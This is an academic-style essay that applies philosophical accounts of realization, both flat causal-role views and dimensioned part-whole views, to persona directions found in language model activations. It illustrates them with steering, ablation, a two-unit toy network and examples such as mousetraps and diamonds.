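# Philosophical theories of realization applied to persona features in language models

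## Characters, activation directions and the idea of realization

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the companies behind chatbots train theirs to continue it as a helpful assistant would. Such an assistant usually shows a character, meaning a stable, recognizable set of dispositions across tasks and conversations. This leaves open whether the character belongs to a mind. Researchers have found directions in these models' internal activations that correlate with the character on display and give some control over it. Philosophers have developed rival accounts of realization, the relation that many of them think brain states have to mental states. Roughly, one property or state realizes another when the second is present because the first is, and the first is sufficient for the second without causing it. Together, these two lines of work raise the question of whether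 a direction inside a model could realize a character, and what experiments would have to show to justify that claim.

*This Is So Claude!* (Loi 2026) starts from people who read an unfamiliar reply and find it "so Claude", after Anthropic's family of models. Stock phrases explain some of these judgments. But if the judgments held up after experimenters removed the branding and catchphrases, Loi argues, the best explanation would be a real organization of dispositions. This organization would let people predict unseen replies, much as a practised listener can recognize a new guitar solo as Gilmour-like. Loi adds a more speculative hypothesis that several dispositions may occur together because they have a compact and causally effective realization in the model's activations. Loi treats neither hypothesis as confirmed, and thinks the one about activations would need its own predictions and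 interventions.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* records a Twitter exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, asked what Chalmers would then say about a model that is writing John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. It sounds odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and if it realizes only its conception of him, that begins to sound like role-play again. Their dispute is about a whole model and the character it presents, whereas a persona direction is a much smaller candidate for the realizer that researchers can measure and alter.

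### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its result to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One such run, from token to prediction, is called a forward pass.

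Information from earlier in the conversation reaches the current token through attention. Whenever the model processes a token, each attention layer computes and stores two vectors for it: a key, which is used to look it up, and a value, which holds the information. At a later token, the same layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds the values to the current residual stream in proportion to how well their keys match. Beckmann and Butlin's example is the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries *Michael* forward to *Jordan*, the layers there combine the two and retrieve *plays basketball*, and attention carries that to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 parallel attention heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions), and each link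 carries 128 numbers.

An activation vector therefore belongs to one layer at one token. A character persists across tokens, partly because of stored keys and values that are not part of the vector a researcher measures. The weights, the fixed numbers set by training, are not part of that vector either.

### From contrasting prompts to a persona direction

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space, which can involve all the numbers at once. A persona direction, or persona vector, is a direction along which activations vary with a character or a character trait. The usual recipe for finding one is short. Get the model to show the trait, get it to show the opposite, average the activations in each condition, and subtract:

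d = (average of h with the trait) − (average of h without it)

v = d / ‖d‖

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some chosen layer, and ‖d‖ is the length of d, so v has length one.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates contrasting prompts from only a trait's name, such as "evil" or sycophancy, and a plain-language description of it. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the pipeline uses five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under these prompts, and the pipeline averages the activations over all the tokens of its answers. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead extracts directions for the Big Five personality traits from 200 pairs of sentences per trait, using the activations at only the last token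 of each sentence. The sentences in each pair are alike in length, topic and syntax. For a persona low in conscientiousness, it flips the sign of the direction for high conscientiousness.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a whole character than these single traits. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They put 240 questions to each role under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 responses per role, and used a second language model to remove responses that did not fit the role. They then averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean of the roles from the mean for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, lies close to the main dimension along which the roles differ. However, covering 70% of the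 variation among roles took between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model. The default assistant sits at one extreme of the main dimension and somewhere in the middle of the others, so a character's position on the Assistant Axis alone leaves much about that character unspecified.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common and keeps every difference, including irrelevant ones. An "evil" answer differs from a kind one in vocabulary and subject matter as well as character. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and warns that it may also encode content or style. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) held the content fixed by generating a response once, under a neutral prompt, and then running the identical tokens through the model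 after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Any difference in the activations has to come from how the prompt describes the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions instead of one, and about 82% of it lay outside a comparable set for style. The remaining stylistic component is therefore modest in that one 14-billion-parameter model, but subtracting activations from different answers doesn't ensure that it will be.

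### Projection, steering and ablation

With a direction of length one in hand, researchers can do three things, each of which takes a line of algebra.

Projection: x = h · v

Steering: h′ = h + αv

Ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

The projection x measures how far the activation vector extends along v. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. Steering adds α times v to the activation vector while the model runs, which raises x by α. Ablation removes the component along v, which sets x to zero. Neither operation changes anything at right angles to v at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers compute with the altered vector and may add a component along v again, which is a reason to ablate at more than one layer. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes an implementation that ablates at every layer and every token position.

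Lu and colleagues also use a conditional kind of steering, which they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The intervention raises the projection onto the Assistant Axis to a threshold τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This keeps the model within a normal range along the axis.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out a reason that steering strengths are hard to compare across papers. Ablation depends only on where the direction vector points, because its length drops out of the calculation, but steering also depends on its length. Some steering procedures add the raw difference d and others rescale it first, so a coefficient α of 2 may produce a small displacement in one experiment and a large one in another.

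### Realization

*Realization* (Wilson and Craver, 2006) traces the use of the term "realization" in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam's 1960 paper "Minds and Machines". Putnam drew an analogy with Turing machines, which are abstract computers. A table defines such a machine completely by listing, for each state and input symbol, which symbol to write and which state to enter next. It doesn't specify what the states are made of, so the machine could be built from gears or transistors. The central requirement, according to *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, is that causal relations among the physical states mirror the formal relations among the machine's states. Putnam proposed that mental states are related to brain states as a Turing machine's states are related to its hardware.

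On this picture, realization is weaker than identity. In *Robots* (1964), Putnam imagines a community of robots whose scientists discover that a certain electronic switch, flip-flop 72, is on whenever something looks red to one of them. Some robot philosophers conclude that seeing red *is* having flip-flop 72 on. Putnam thinks they are wrong, because robots with the same psychology but a different physical make-up could have the "sensation" of red without having a flip-flop 72. He makes the same argument about animals in *The nature of mental states* (1975). If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but hunger goes with a different physical and chemical state in each, then hunger is not identical with either state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some psychological state would turn out like this.

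Wilson and Craver reduce realization to a schema in which an object's having property B realizes that object's having property A. B is enough for A, but A could be present without B, so the relation is one-way, whereas identity holds in both directions. The schema also requires a bearer, an individual that has both properties. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the model, an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights, from a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation. Only a running system has activations, so if an activation's projection onto a persona direction is to realize a character, the bearer must be some sort of running system rather than a file of weights.

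Wilson and Craver's example of a mousetrap shows how realization differs from causation. A factory causes the trap to have the power to catch mice, and a dead mouse is an effect of the trap's using that power. The arrangement of the trigger, latch and bar realizes the power. Once these parts are in place, the trap has the power without any further process, because having the power consists in having its parts arranged that way. Most writers therefore assume that the realizer and what it realizes exist at the same time. Wilson and Craver don't make this a strict rule, since some things are what they are partly because of their history (a perfect forgery of a dollar bill is still not a dollar bill), but they grant that causal powers seem to depend only on present properties.

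Traps also illustrate multiple realization, in which different kinds of realizer in different systems realize the same kind of property. Neck-snappers, balance cages and pit traps all catch mice. Two models can likewise behave alike while their activations have nothing in common number for number, but this may be only a trivial case of multiple realization. Wilson and Craver report a relevant caution from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. If silicon chips replaced the neurons in a brain, and each chip contributed to thought by passing on the same signals as its neuron had, Shapiro would call the result at best a trivial case, because the chips would do the work in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimension of difference among roles sorts those roles almost identically in models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with correlations above 0.92. The coordinates differ from model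 to model, but if the dimension does the same thing in each, Shapiro's test would not count this as interesting variety. Multiple realization can also appear to be everywhere because a character is described coarsely ("kind") and activations are described finely, to several decimal places. Wilson and Craver report the same complaint about philosophers who compare "pain" in general with the fine detail of human and octopus brains.

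Wilson and Craver also think that the concept of realization has to serve both metaphysicians of mind and cognitive scientists. Metaphysicians want to know whether the mind is anything over and above the brain, how a mental state can cause anything, and what multiple realization involves. Cognitive scientists want to know which neural structures matter to a given capacity, how this varies between populations, and how the capacity works step by step. What satisfies one group may be useless to the other. Experiments showing that the hippocampus is involved in episodic memory are almost no help in assessing physicalism, and a deep explanation of why neural networks produce minds at all might not help a researcher understand hallucinations in schizophrenia. Wilson and Craver hope for an account that at least does not set the two groups at odds. They admit that cognitive scientists hardly ever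 use the word "realization". Scientists speak of neural correlates, substrates and mechanisms, and philosophers who translate these terms into talk of realization may be adding something that was not there.

Interpretability researchers are in the same position as cognitive scientists. Anthropic describes persona vectors as patterns that *control* character traits, which is a claim about what happens when someone changes them and does not address whether they realize anything. Putnam, Wilson and Craver were not writing about persona directions, so using their ideas to decide whether such a direction realizes a character requires a separate argument.

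### A toy network and the question

Real models are too large to reason about by hand, so a network of two units can stand in for them. Its activations are 0.72 and 0.96. Suppose that averaging and subtracting has yielded the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection is

x = (0.72 × 0.6) + (0.96 × 0.8) = 1.2

A second coordinate, y, runs along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to v, and comes out at zero. All the activity in the two units therefore lies along v at present. The network behaves as follows:

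- It comforts upset users if x is at least 1.
- It declines to mock people if x + y is at least 1.
- It produces only gibberish if x is at least 5, whatever the other rules say.
- A display attached to it prints x, and nothing in the network depends on the display.

The network's character consists of the first two dispositions. It has both now, even if no upset user ever writes in, because a disposition concerns what the network would do. Ablating v reduces the activations to (0, 0) and removes both dispositions. Steering by 4 brings x to 5.2, which produces gibberish. The second disposition can also be produced without v. With x at 0 and y at 1, the network would still decline to mock people, though it wouldn't comfort anyone.

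Having x at 1.2 could be merely a sign of the character, just as the number on the display is a sign of x. That number tracks x perfectly, but smashing the display would not change how the network treats people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the general problem to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but that does not mean the pond represents the word. In the toy network, we can tell that x is more than a sign because the rules use x, but nobody has such rules for a real model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) could predict which of two ways a Llama model would respond under pressure, with an accuracy of 0.87, from its residual stream before it had written anything. This would be possible even if the activation direction were only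 a sign of the coming response. The evidence that the direction affects the response came from adding and removing it.

The value of x could be a cause of the character rather than its realizer. When an upset user writes in, x at 1.2 helps to cause the comforting reply. But that reply is one exercise of the character, which is the standing disposition to give such replies. In the toy network, the disposition is present as soon as x has that value, so x seems more like the mousetrap's parts than like the factory that made it. The relation is less clear in a transformer, where a projection in an early layer helps to produce the activations of later layers. It might therefore cause the state that realizes the character without being that state.

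Having x at 1.2 could instead be part of the realizer. Given the network's rules, it is enough for comforting upset users, but declining to mock them also requires that y not fall below −0.2. Even for comforting, the rules matter, since a network with a threshold of 2 would not comfort anyone at the same value of x. One can reply that the rules are background conditions, just as a key opens a door only if there is a lock, and that x is still what we should identify as the realizer. Philosophers distinguish core realizers from total realizers to handle such cases.

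The remaining possibility is that having x at 1.2 is the character's full realizer. Experiments that raise and lower x do not distinguish this from the last two answers. If steering produces the character and ablation removes it, the projection is more than a sign of the character, but it could still be a cause, a part or a full realizer. Deciding among these depends on what realizing a character requires beyond making a difference to it, and the philosophical accounts disagree about that.

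## The flat account: the realizer fills the character's causal role

On the account associated with Jaegwon Kim, and with Sydney Shoemaker's earlier work, a property realizes a character by having the causes and effects that define the character. The idea comes from functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple theory of pain. In this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and (unless a stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. These causes and effects make up pain's causal role. If the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres fills this role in people, then people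 are in pain when their C-fibres fire.

Kim builds the account on what he calls second-order properties. A second-order property is the property of having some property that meets a condition. Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, reports Kim's example of having a primary colour, which is having a colour that yields the whole spectrum when mixed with suitable others. Something can have a primary colour by being red, by being blue or by being green. In the causal-role account, the condition is that the property fills a certain role. Endicott, in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, gives a formal statement, which comes to this. Property G realizes property F if and only if:

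- some object x has both G and F,
- F is the property of having some property or other that fills causal role R, and
- G fills R.

Now let F be a character. Being a kind assistant would be having some property that leads an AI to comfort people in distress, turn down requests for mockery, and so on. Whichever property does this in a particular network realizes kindness there.

Kim thinks that the property of having property Q is just Q, so a character would be identical with whatever fills its role. David (1997) explains in *Kim's Functionalism* that this leaves Kim with human pain, dog pain and Martian pain, each a physical state, and with a general *concept* of pain but no general property. David compares this to the word "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If Kim is right and different properties fill the kindness role in Claude and in Llama, calling both models kind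 is like calling both minerals jade. Most functionalists who speak of second-order properties instead keep the role property and its filler apart, as Endicott's formula does.

### Gillett's two conditions

The label "flat" comes from Carl Gillett, a critic of such accounts. He thinks they fail for cases like the hardness of a diamond, where the atoms' properties do the realizing. His conditions concern property instances, meaning particular cases of something's having a property, such as this apple's being red. On a flat view, instance X realizes instance Y only if:

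- (I) the same individual has both, and
- (II) the causal powers that make Y the kind of instance it is match powers that X contributes, though X may contribute others as well.

The causal-role account satisfies (I) because the formula mentions only one object. It satisfies (II) because the filler does whatever defines the role. (Shoemaker's later version of the flat view instead makes the realized property's powers a subset of the realizer's.) Gozzano points out that a second-order property therefore has no powers beyond those of its filler on a given occasion, just as red doesn't gain any powers by being a primary colour. If someone says that a model comforted a user because it is kind, the property that fills the kindness role did all the causing.

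Kim and Shoemaker may not accept these conditions as Gillett words them. Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, point out that Kim's remarks fit a relation between properties at least as well as one between instances, and that Shoemaker is explicit that he means properties. They also think that a relation between instances leads to a contradiction. Philosophers use the concept of realization partly to make sense of multiple realization, but an instance can't recur with a different realizer, so if only instances had realizers, nothing would be multiply realizable. Endicott, in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion* (2010), replies that realization can be defined for properties and then extended to their instances, so that both have realizers.

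Polger and Shapiro would not accept properties as realizers either, because they say that only things can do anything. They agree that the core of the flat approach is playing a functional role, but for them the realizer of pain is a concrete physical thing that does what is distinctive of pain. The realizer of an assistant's character would then be the running system, and having a certain projection could only help to explain how the system plays the part. This rules out saying that a persona vector *is* a character, but I doubt that it changes which experiments are worth running, since on either description one wants to know which property matters.

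### Orders of property and levels of object

On Kim's account, a second-order property is at the same level as its fillers because the same object has them all. A character would therefore be at the same level as the activations that fill its role, although the term "second-order" can suggest that it is higher. Kim distinguishes a property's order, which depends on how we specify the property, from its level, which depends on the object that has it. A table is at a higher level than its molecules, and its mass of ten kilograms gives it powers that no molecule's mass gives to the molecule. Gozzano notes that this is far from the usual picture, in which each science has its own level. Weighing 65 kilograms, believing something and being Italian belong to physics, psychology and politics, but Kim puts them at one level because the same person has all three.

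Gozzano also finds a difficulty in this account. The firing of C-fibres happens to the fibres and is not a property of the person. But the person has the property of *having C-fibres that fire*, which Kim calls a micro-based property, meaning one that a whole has because of what its parts are like. This lets Kim keep pain and its realizer at the same level. However, the person has that property only because the fibres are firing, and the property can fill the pain role only because of what the fibres do. Gozzano concludes that Kim can't explain why this property realizes pain without letting lower-level properties determine higher-level ones.

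### The same-bearer problem for directions

Kim and Gillett did not have language models in mind, and applying the flat account to one first requires identifying what has the character. I take this to be the network, since it holds the conversations. A persona direction is a list of numbers and has no character, so the direction for "evil" is not itself evil. An activation vector at layer 20 has a projection onto the direction, but it doesn't hold conversations. By condition (I), the candidate realizer must therefore be a property of the network, such as having a layer-20 activation whose projection onto the direction is at least 1. This property is the counterpart of having C-fibres that fire.

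*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, shows what such a property might look like in practice. It measures the projection at layer 20, averaged over all the tokens of a response, and steers at the same layer. This average is a property of the network during a stretch of text, which suits a character better than a reading at one token would.

It is still unclear which "network" is meant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition of a language model, but a model can run thousands of conversations at once, with a different projection in each. A single running conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, is a better fit. They also consider narrower and wider candidates for what counts as a mind. As Loi describes them, one is the part of a conversation during which the activations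 stay within a single persona region, and another groups all such parts across a model's conversations. If the bearer of a character were one of these parts, its projection would help determine where the bearer begins and ends, so ablating the direction might end the bearer instead of changing its character. If the bearer is the whole virtual instance, it can have a character and then lose it, which is how people usually interpret steering and ablation experiments.

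A harder problem is that no forward pass is running while a chatbot waits for the user's next message, so there are no activations to project. If the assistant is still kind while it waits, something other than the current projection must realize its kindness. A defender could choose a more durable property, that of having a projection of at least 1 *whenever it writes a reply*. The virtual instance could have this property while idle because of its weights and its stored keys and values. But this property is itself a disposition, and the projection is now what the disposition produces. The defender could also say that a virtual instance has a character only while it is running. That is less odd than it sounds if the bearer is a process, but it gives up some of the stability people associate with character.

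### Writing out a role

As Gozzano presents it, Kim's method for finding a realizer is to define the target by its causal role, find the property that fills that role, and explain how it does so. Researchers studying persona vectors tend to start with a trait's name and search for its realizer without first defining the causal role. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, for instance, a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it expresses the intended persona, but the score doesn't specify which inputs should produce such replies. *Persona Vectors in Games* comes closer to defining a role because it also records choices in defined situations, such as how many dollars a model shares in the Dictator Game and whether it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

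Here is a small role for a kind assistant, written in a form that David Lewis developed from the work of Frank Ramsey. The letters replace the names of internal states. There are states P, Q, S and T such that:

- instructions to be caring tend to cause P, which tends to last from one turn to the next,
- a message from someone upset tends to cause Q,
- P and Q together tend to cause S, which tends to cause comforting words, and
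- P and a request to mock someone together tend to cause T, which tends to cause a refusal.

The instructions, messages and requests are inputs, the comforting words and the refusal are outputs, and the rest are internal transitions. Suppose that having a projection of at least 1 at layer 20 satisfies every condition on P. Does that property fill the whole kindness role, or only one place in it?

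The best argument that the realizer fills the role relies on how functionalists treat pain. A Ramsey sentence defines a whole family of states at once, so C-fibre firing only has to fill pain's place and doesn't also have to be the belief that something is wrong with the body. David makes a similar point when he says that an internal state may do some of its job via other internal states. If kindness is P, then a projection that fits P is enough to realize kindness. Some of the evidence also looks favourable, since P should look like one property that changes several sorts of output. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which steering along persona and trait directions reproduced, weakened or reversed behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal.

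But a character is a set of dispositions, and P is only one of the states that produce them. If kindness is the whole pattern, its realizer must also include whatever fills the places of Q, S and T. The defender can avoid this by defining a coarser role that leaves out the intermediate states. Kindness would then be having some property that leads from upset messages to comforting words and from requests for mockery to refusals. The projection may fill this whole role. The coarser role is also arguably more faithful, since dispositions are usually specified by their triggers and manifestations.

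It also admits too many properties. *Having instructions to be caring earlier in the conversation* is a property of the same virtual instance, and it too leads from upset messages to comforting words. Most people would call the instructions a cause of the character. The longer version of the role excludes them by listing them as an input, but in that version P is only one place among four. Neighbouring layers raise a similar worry. The projection at layer 19 may fit P about as well as the one at layer 20, but functionalists normally require that only one family of states in each individual satisfies the definition. The natural repair is to treat the projections at several layers as one property.

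The evidence on whether real projections fit P is mixed. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* notes that steering vectors can generalize unevenly across prompts. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that linear directions for the Big Five personality traits worked well as probes, which read a trait off the activations, but less well for steering. A projection that is easy to read but has little influence on behaviour is closer to a gauge than to P. If a projection produces comforting replies only when users phrase their distress in certain ways, it fills a narrower role than kindness.

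### The work of the later layers

Suppose the projection passes all these tests. An obvious objection is that it still does very little by itself. In a model with 80 layers, 60 come after layer 20, and those layers still have to identify what the user is upset about and produce words that would help.

Gozzano uses an example to show how much a role depends on the surrounding system. A metal disc turns inside a ring. In an engine's air intake, the engine runs when the disc is open and stops when it is closed. In an electric circuit, current flows only when the disc is closed. Someone who doesn't know where the device is installed can describe the disc's position but can't say which role that position fills. Similarly, a projection of at least 1 has no connection with kindness until one specifies the weights that come after it.

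The defender can accept all of this, because anything that fills a causal role does so with help. C-fibres don't make anyone wince without motor neurons and muscles, and we don't conclude that the muscles are part of pain. Endicott, discussing a different objection, allows that a realizer might be only an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. He thinks the line between realizers and background conditions is hard to draw and often depends on our interests.

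I think this reply is right about muscles but dismisses later layers too quickly. Muscles serve every kind of movement, so they contribute nothing specific to pain. In a jukebox with its selector at B7, inserting a coin plays a particular song, so by the coarse version of the test, the selector's position realizes the disposition to play that song. But everything distinctive about the song is on the record, and the selector only picks the record. A persona direction could work the same way, if the details of what a kind assistant notices and says are stored in later weights that do little else.

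Some of the evidence favours the defender. Lu and colleagues elicited hundreds of roles from the same models without retraining them, and describe the default assistant as a character that models can drift away from. The weights don't change during the drift, so they can't by themselves explain the difference in character. This makes it reasonable to treat much of the later machinery as background, but it doesn't show that all of that machinery is general-purpose, because fixed weights can include parts that are used only for some characters. Settling this would require testing whether the later computations that a kind assistant relies on also serve unkind ones. Even then, someone would have to explain how the projection fills its role. Endicott, who thinks that flat and dimensioned accounts are compatible, leaves that job to a dimensioned account.

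### The role in the toy network

In the toy network, we can check directly whether a property fills the role of comforting upset users and declining to mock people. *Having a display that reads at least 1* easily meets condition (I), because it and the character are both properties of the network with its display attached. It fails condition (II) because nothing in the network depends on the display, so the property lacks the causal powers that the role requires.

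*Having x at least 1* does much better, but as long as x stays below 5 it is enough only for the comforting, since the refusals require x + y to be at least 1. Suppose the two activations were 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.72 and 0.96:

x = (1 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1

y = (1 × −0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.5

The sum is 0.5, so this network would comfort an upset user and then mock someone on request. A researcher who measured only the projection onto v would find it just high enough and credit the network with a character it lacks.

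At the network's actual values, with x at 1.2 and y at 0, both dispositions are present. In Endicott's terms, having x between 1 and 5 is an INUS condition. It is not sufficient by itself, but it is sufficient together with y of at least 0, which would not be sufficient without it. The combination isn't necessary, because x at 1.2 with y at −0.1 would also be sufficient. So a defender who counts the value of y as background can say that x realizes the character.

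Without that allowance, the filler must be the property of having both 1 ≤ x < 5 and x + y ≥ 1. The whole network has this property, and under the network's rules the property is enough for both dispositions, so it meets both of Gillett's conditions. But checking for it takes two measurements, and the projection onto v supplies only one.

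## The dimensioned account: a whole realized by its parts

Neither of the toy network's two activations comforts anyone or turns down a request. Only the network does these things, so on the flat account the realizer of its character has to be a property of the whole network. Carl Gillett thinks that realizers in the sciences are usually properties of a thing's parts, and that the parts do humbler things than the whole does. Polger and Shapiro quote his definition in order to criticize it. It concerns an individual s with a property G, and some instances of properties or relations, F1 to Fn. These realize s's instance of G when, and only when:

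- s has the causal powers that make an instance of G the kind of instance it is,
- s has them in virtue of powers that F1 to Fn contribute to s or to its constituents, and
- the dependence does not also run the other way.

A property's causal powers are what it enables its bearer to do in given circumstances. For example, sharpness enables a pin to pierce cloth. Gillett calls his account of realization "dimensioned", in contrast to "flat" accounts.

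Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, apply the definition to a water molecule, which is polar, meaning one side is more negatively charged than the other. Each hydrogen atom attracts electrons with a strength of 2.2 on the Pauling scale, the oxygen atom attracts them with a strength of 3.44, and the two bonds meet at an angle of 105°. Electrons therefore cluster near the oxygen and make that side negative. The polarity depends on both the strengths, which are properties of the atoms, and the angle, which is a relation among them. If the two bonds pointed in opposite directions, their charge imbalances would cancel and the molecule would not be polar. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022) explains that these imbalances are vectors, and that molecules are equally polar if their bonds' vectors have the same sum.

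The later versions of the definition also mention background conditions. For example, a light-sensitive protein in the eye responds to its usual wavelengths only within a limited temperature range.

### The diamond

A diamond can scratch glass, but none of its carbon atoms can. A carbon atom can bond to its neighbours and help hold them in place. When a great many atoms do this in a regular lattice, they form a very hard stone. Gillett thinks it is clear that the atoms' bonding and alignment realize the diamond's hardness.

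The diamond example meets neither of the flat account's conditions. The first requires one individual to have both the realizer and the property it realizes, but the atoms have the bonding properties and the diamond has the hardness. The second requires the realizer to contribute the powers that define the realized property, but an atom's power to bond with its neighbours is not a power to scratch glass. A flat theorist must therefore deny that the atoms' properties realize the hardness. Gillett thinks flat theorists must also deny realization in a "vast swathe" of cases in chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

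In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett describe a case closer to the mind, the channels that let potassium ions pass quickly into or out of a neuron while blocking other ions. Each channel consists of several protein sub-units. When the surrounding charge changes, the sub-units shift relative to one another and together form a gate. No sub-unit is a gate by itself, but biologists explain the gate by what the sub-units do.

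Aizawa and Gillett also explain why realization is not causation. A cause takes time to produce its effect, is wholly distinct from it, and usually transfers energy to it. But the sub-units' properties determine the channel's properties instantly, and the channel is not separate from its sub-units.

### Polger and Shapiro's objections

Polger and Shapiro reply that the diamond example begs the question. Flat theorists never considered the atoms' properties as candidate realizers of the diamond's hardness, because those properties lack the powers that define hardness. The example is a counterexample only to someone who already accepts that the atoms' properties realize the hardness.

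Aizawa and Gillett make the same charge against Kim. Kim argued that if a property has very different realizers, its instances must have different powers, so no scientific law can cover them all. His argument works only if a property gets its powers directly from its realizer, as the flat account holds. If realizers combine to produce a property's powers, different sets of them can produce the same powers, as the atoms in steel and aluminium corkscrews do.

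The diamond example alone can't settle this dispute. Aizawa and Gillett have a better argument. Scientists routinely explain capacities in terms of parts, and a theory of realization for the sciences should describe the relation those explanations rely on. This argument shows that the relation matters, but since scientists seldom call it "realization", it doesn't show that the term is the right one.

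Polger and Shapiro argued that if only instances had realizers, nothing would be multiply realizable. Endicott replied that properties can have realizers too. *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion* supports this reply by comparing realization to supervenience, a relation in which things can't differ in one respect without differing in another. Kim defined supervenience for properties and then extended it to events. A parallel argument would wrongly find a contradiction in that extension. Endicott thinks philosophers may extend "realization" in the same way because it is a technical term, which they can define as broadly as is useful. The everyday word "cause" is different because people already have intuitions about what can be a cause.

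Gillett also denies that only instances have realizers, for different reasons, and he thinks that even an instance can sometimes have more than one kind of realizer. For example, a single long-lasting pain might have different neural realizers at the beginning and the end. Polger and Shapiro mention this possibility but say it leaves out the more familiar case, in which the realizers differ between individuals. Endicott's extension covers that case, so the problem Polger and Shapiro raise seems to be with the wording of Gillett's definition, not with the idea.

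Their complaint that the account merely relabels composition is harder to answer. Philosophers already have words for the familiar fact that the properties of big things depend on those of their small parts. This dependence also takes many forms. A grain of sand contributes to a pile differently from how a gas molecule's energy contributes to the temperature of the gas, or a lever to a corkscrew. Gillett's phrase "in virtue of" covers all of these without explaining how any of them works. Saying that a diamond is hard in virtue of its atoms' properties is as uninformative as saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

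*The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* defends a theory on which only properties have realizers. Organelles instead *constitute* a cell, and the activities of proteins *implement* the contraction of a muscle. The theory also doesn't assign everything a realizer, since nobody has shown that the properties studied in basic physics have one. These restrictions make realization one dependence relation among several, but they don't explain how the properties of parts yield a property of the whole.

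Endicott, in *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, favours a part-whole account but accepts much of the complaint. Someone could agree that the parts fix what the whole is like but think they do so by a brute law that nobody can explain. Gillett's definition differs from that view only in the phrase "in virtue of", which he leaves undefined. In his later version, the parts' mechanisms "implement" those of the whole, but he doesn't define that term either. Polger (2010) similarly distinguishes describing a realization relation from explaining it, and argues that Gillett's account doesn't fit a leading theory of mechanistic explanation.

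Endicott's remedy is to build explanation into the definition. The parts' properties must together be sufficient for the whole's property, given the background conditions, and they must also explain it. Such explanations vary in kind:

- In an aggregate, such as a pile of sand, the parts are interchangeable and their contributions to the total mass simply add up.
- In a mechanism, such as a neuron sending a signal, swapping different parts stops the process, and some parts excite while others inhibit.
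- The diamond lies somewhere in between.

This seems to meet the complaint, because a claim of realization now commits whoever makes it to an explanation that others can check.

### What is realized, and how

Gillett presents the flat and dimensioned accounts as rivals. Endicott thinks that they answer different questions. The flat account says *what* is realized. Hardness is having some property that plays a certain causal role, and the diamond's lattice structure, which is a property of the whole stone, plays it. The dimensioned account says *how*, by explaining how the bonding of individual atoms gives the stone that structure. In the same way, a computer can process an argument of the form "A or B" because of how its logic gates are arranged, and it has that arrangement because of what its individual circuits do. Endicott combines the two accounts in a relation with three places, in which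 a property G of the system realizes F in virtue of properties P1 to Pn of the system's parts. (This formula contains "in virtue of" as well, so it needs the same remedy.)

Gillett objects to the middle term because, once biologists have described a channel's sub-units and their arrangement, he sees no reason to add the further property of *being made up of sub-units arranged in this way*. Endicott grants that the channel by itself gives no reason to add it. But engineers also build voltage-sensitive gates, and anyone who wants a general theory of such gates has to say that the structure of the whole channel is what corresponds to one in a neuron. Polger and Shapiro also reject the compromise, but because they think Gillett is wrong about realization. They compare crediting him with a second kind of realization to calling China's "democracy" another kind of democracy.

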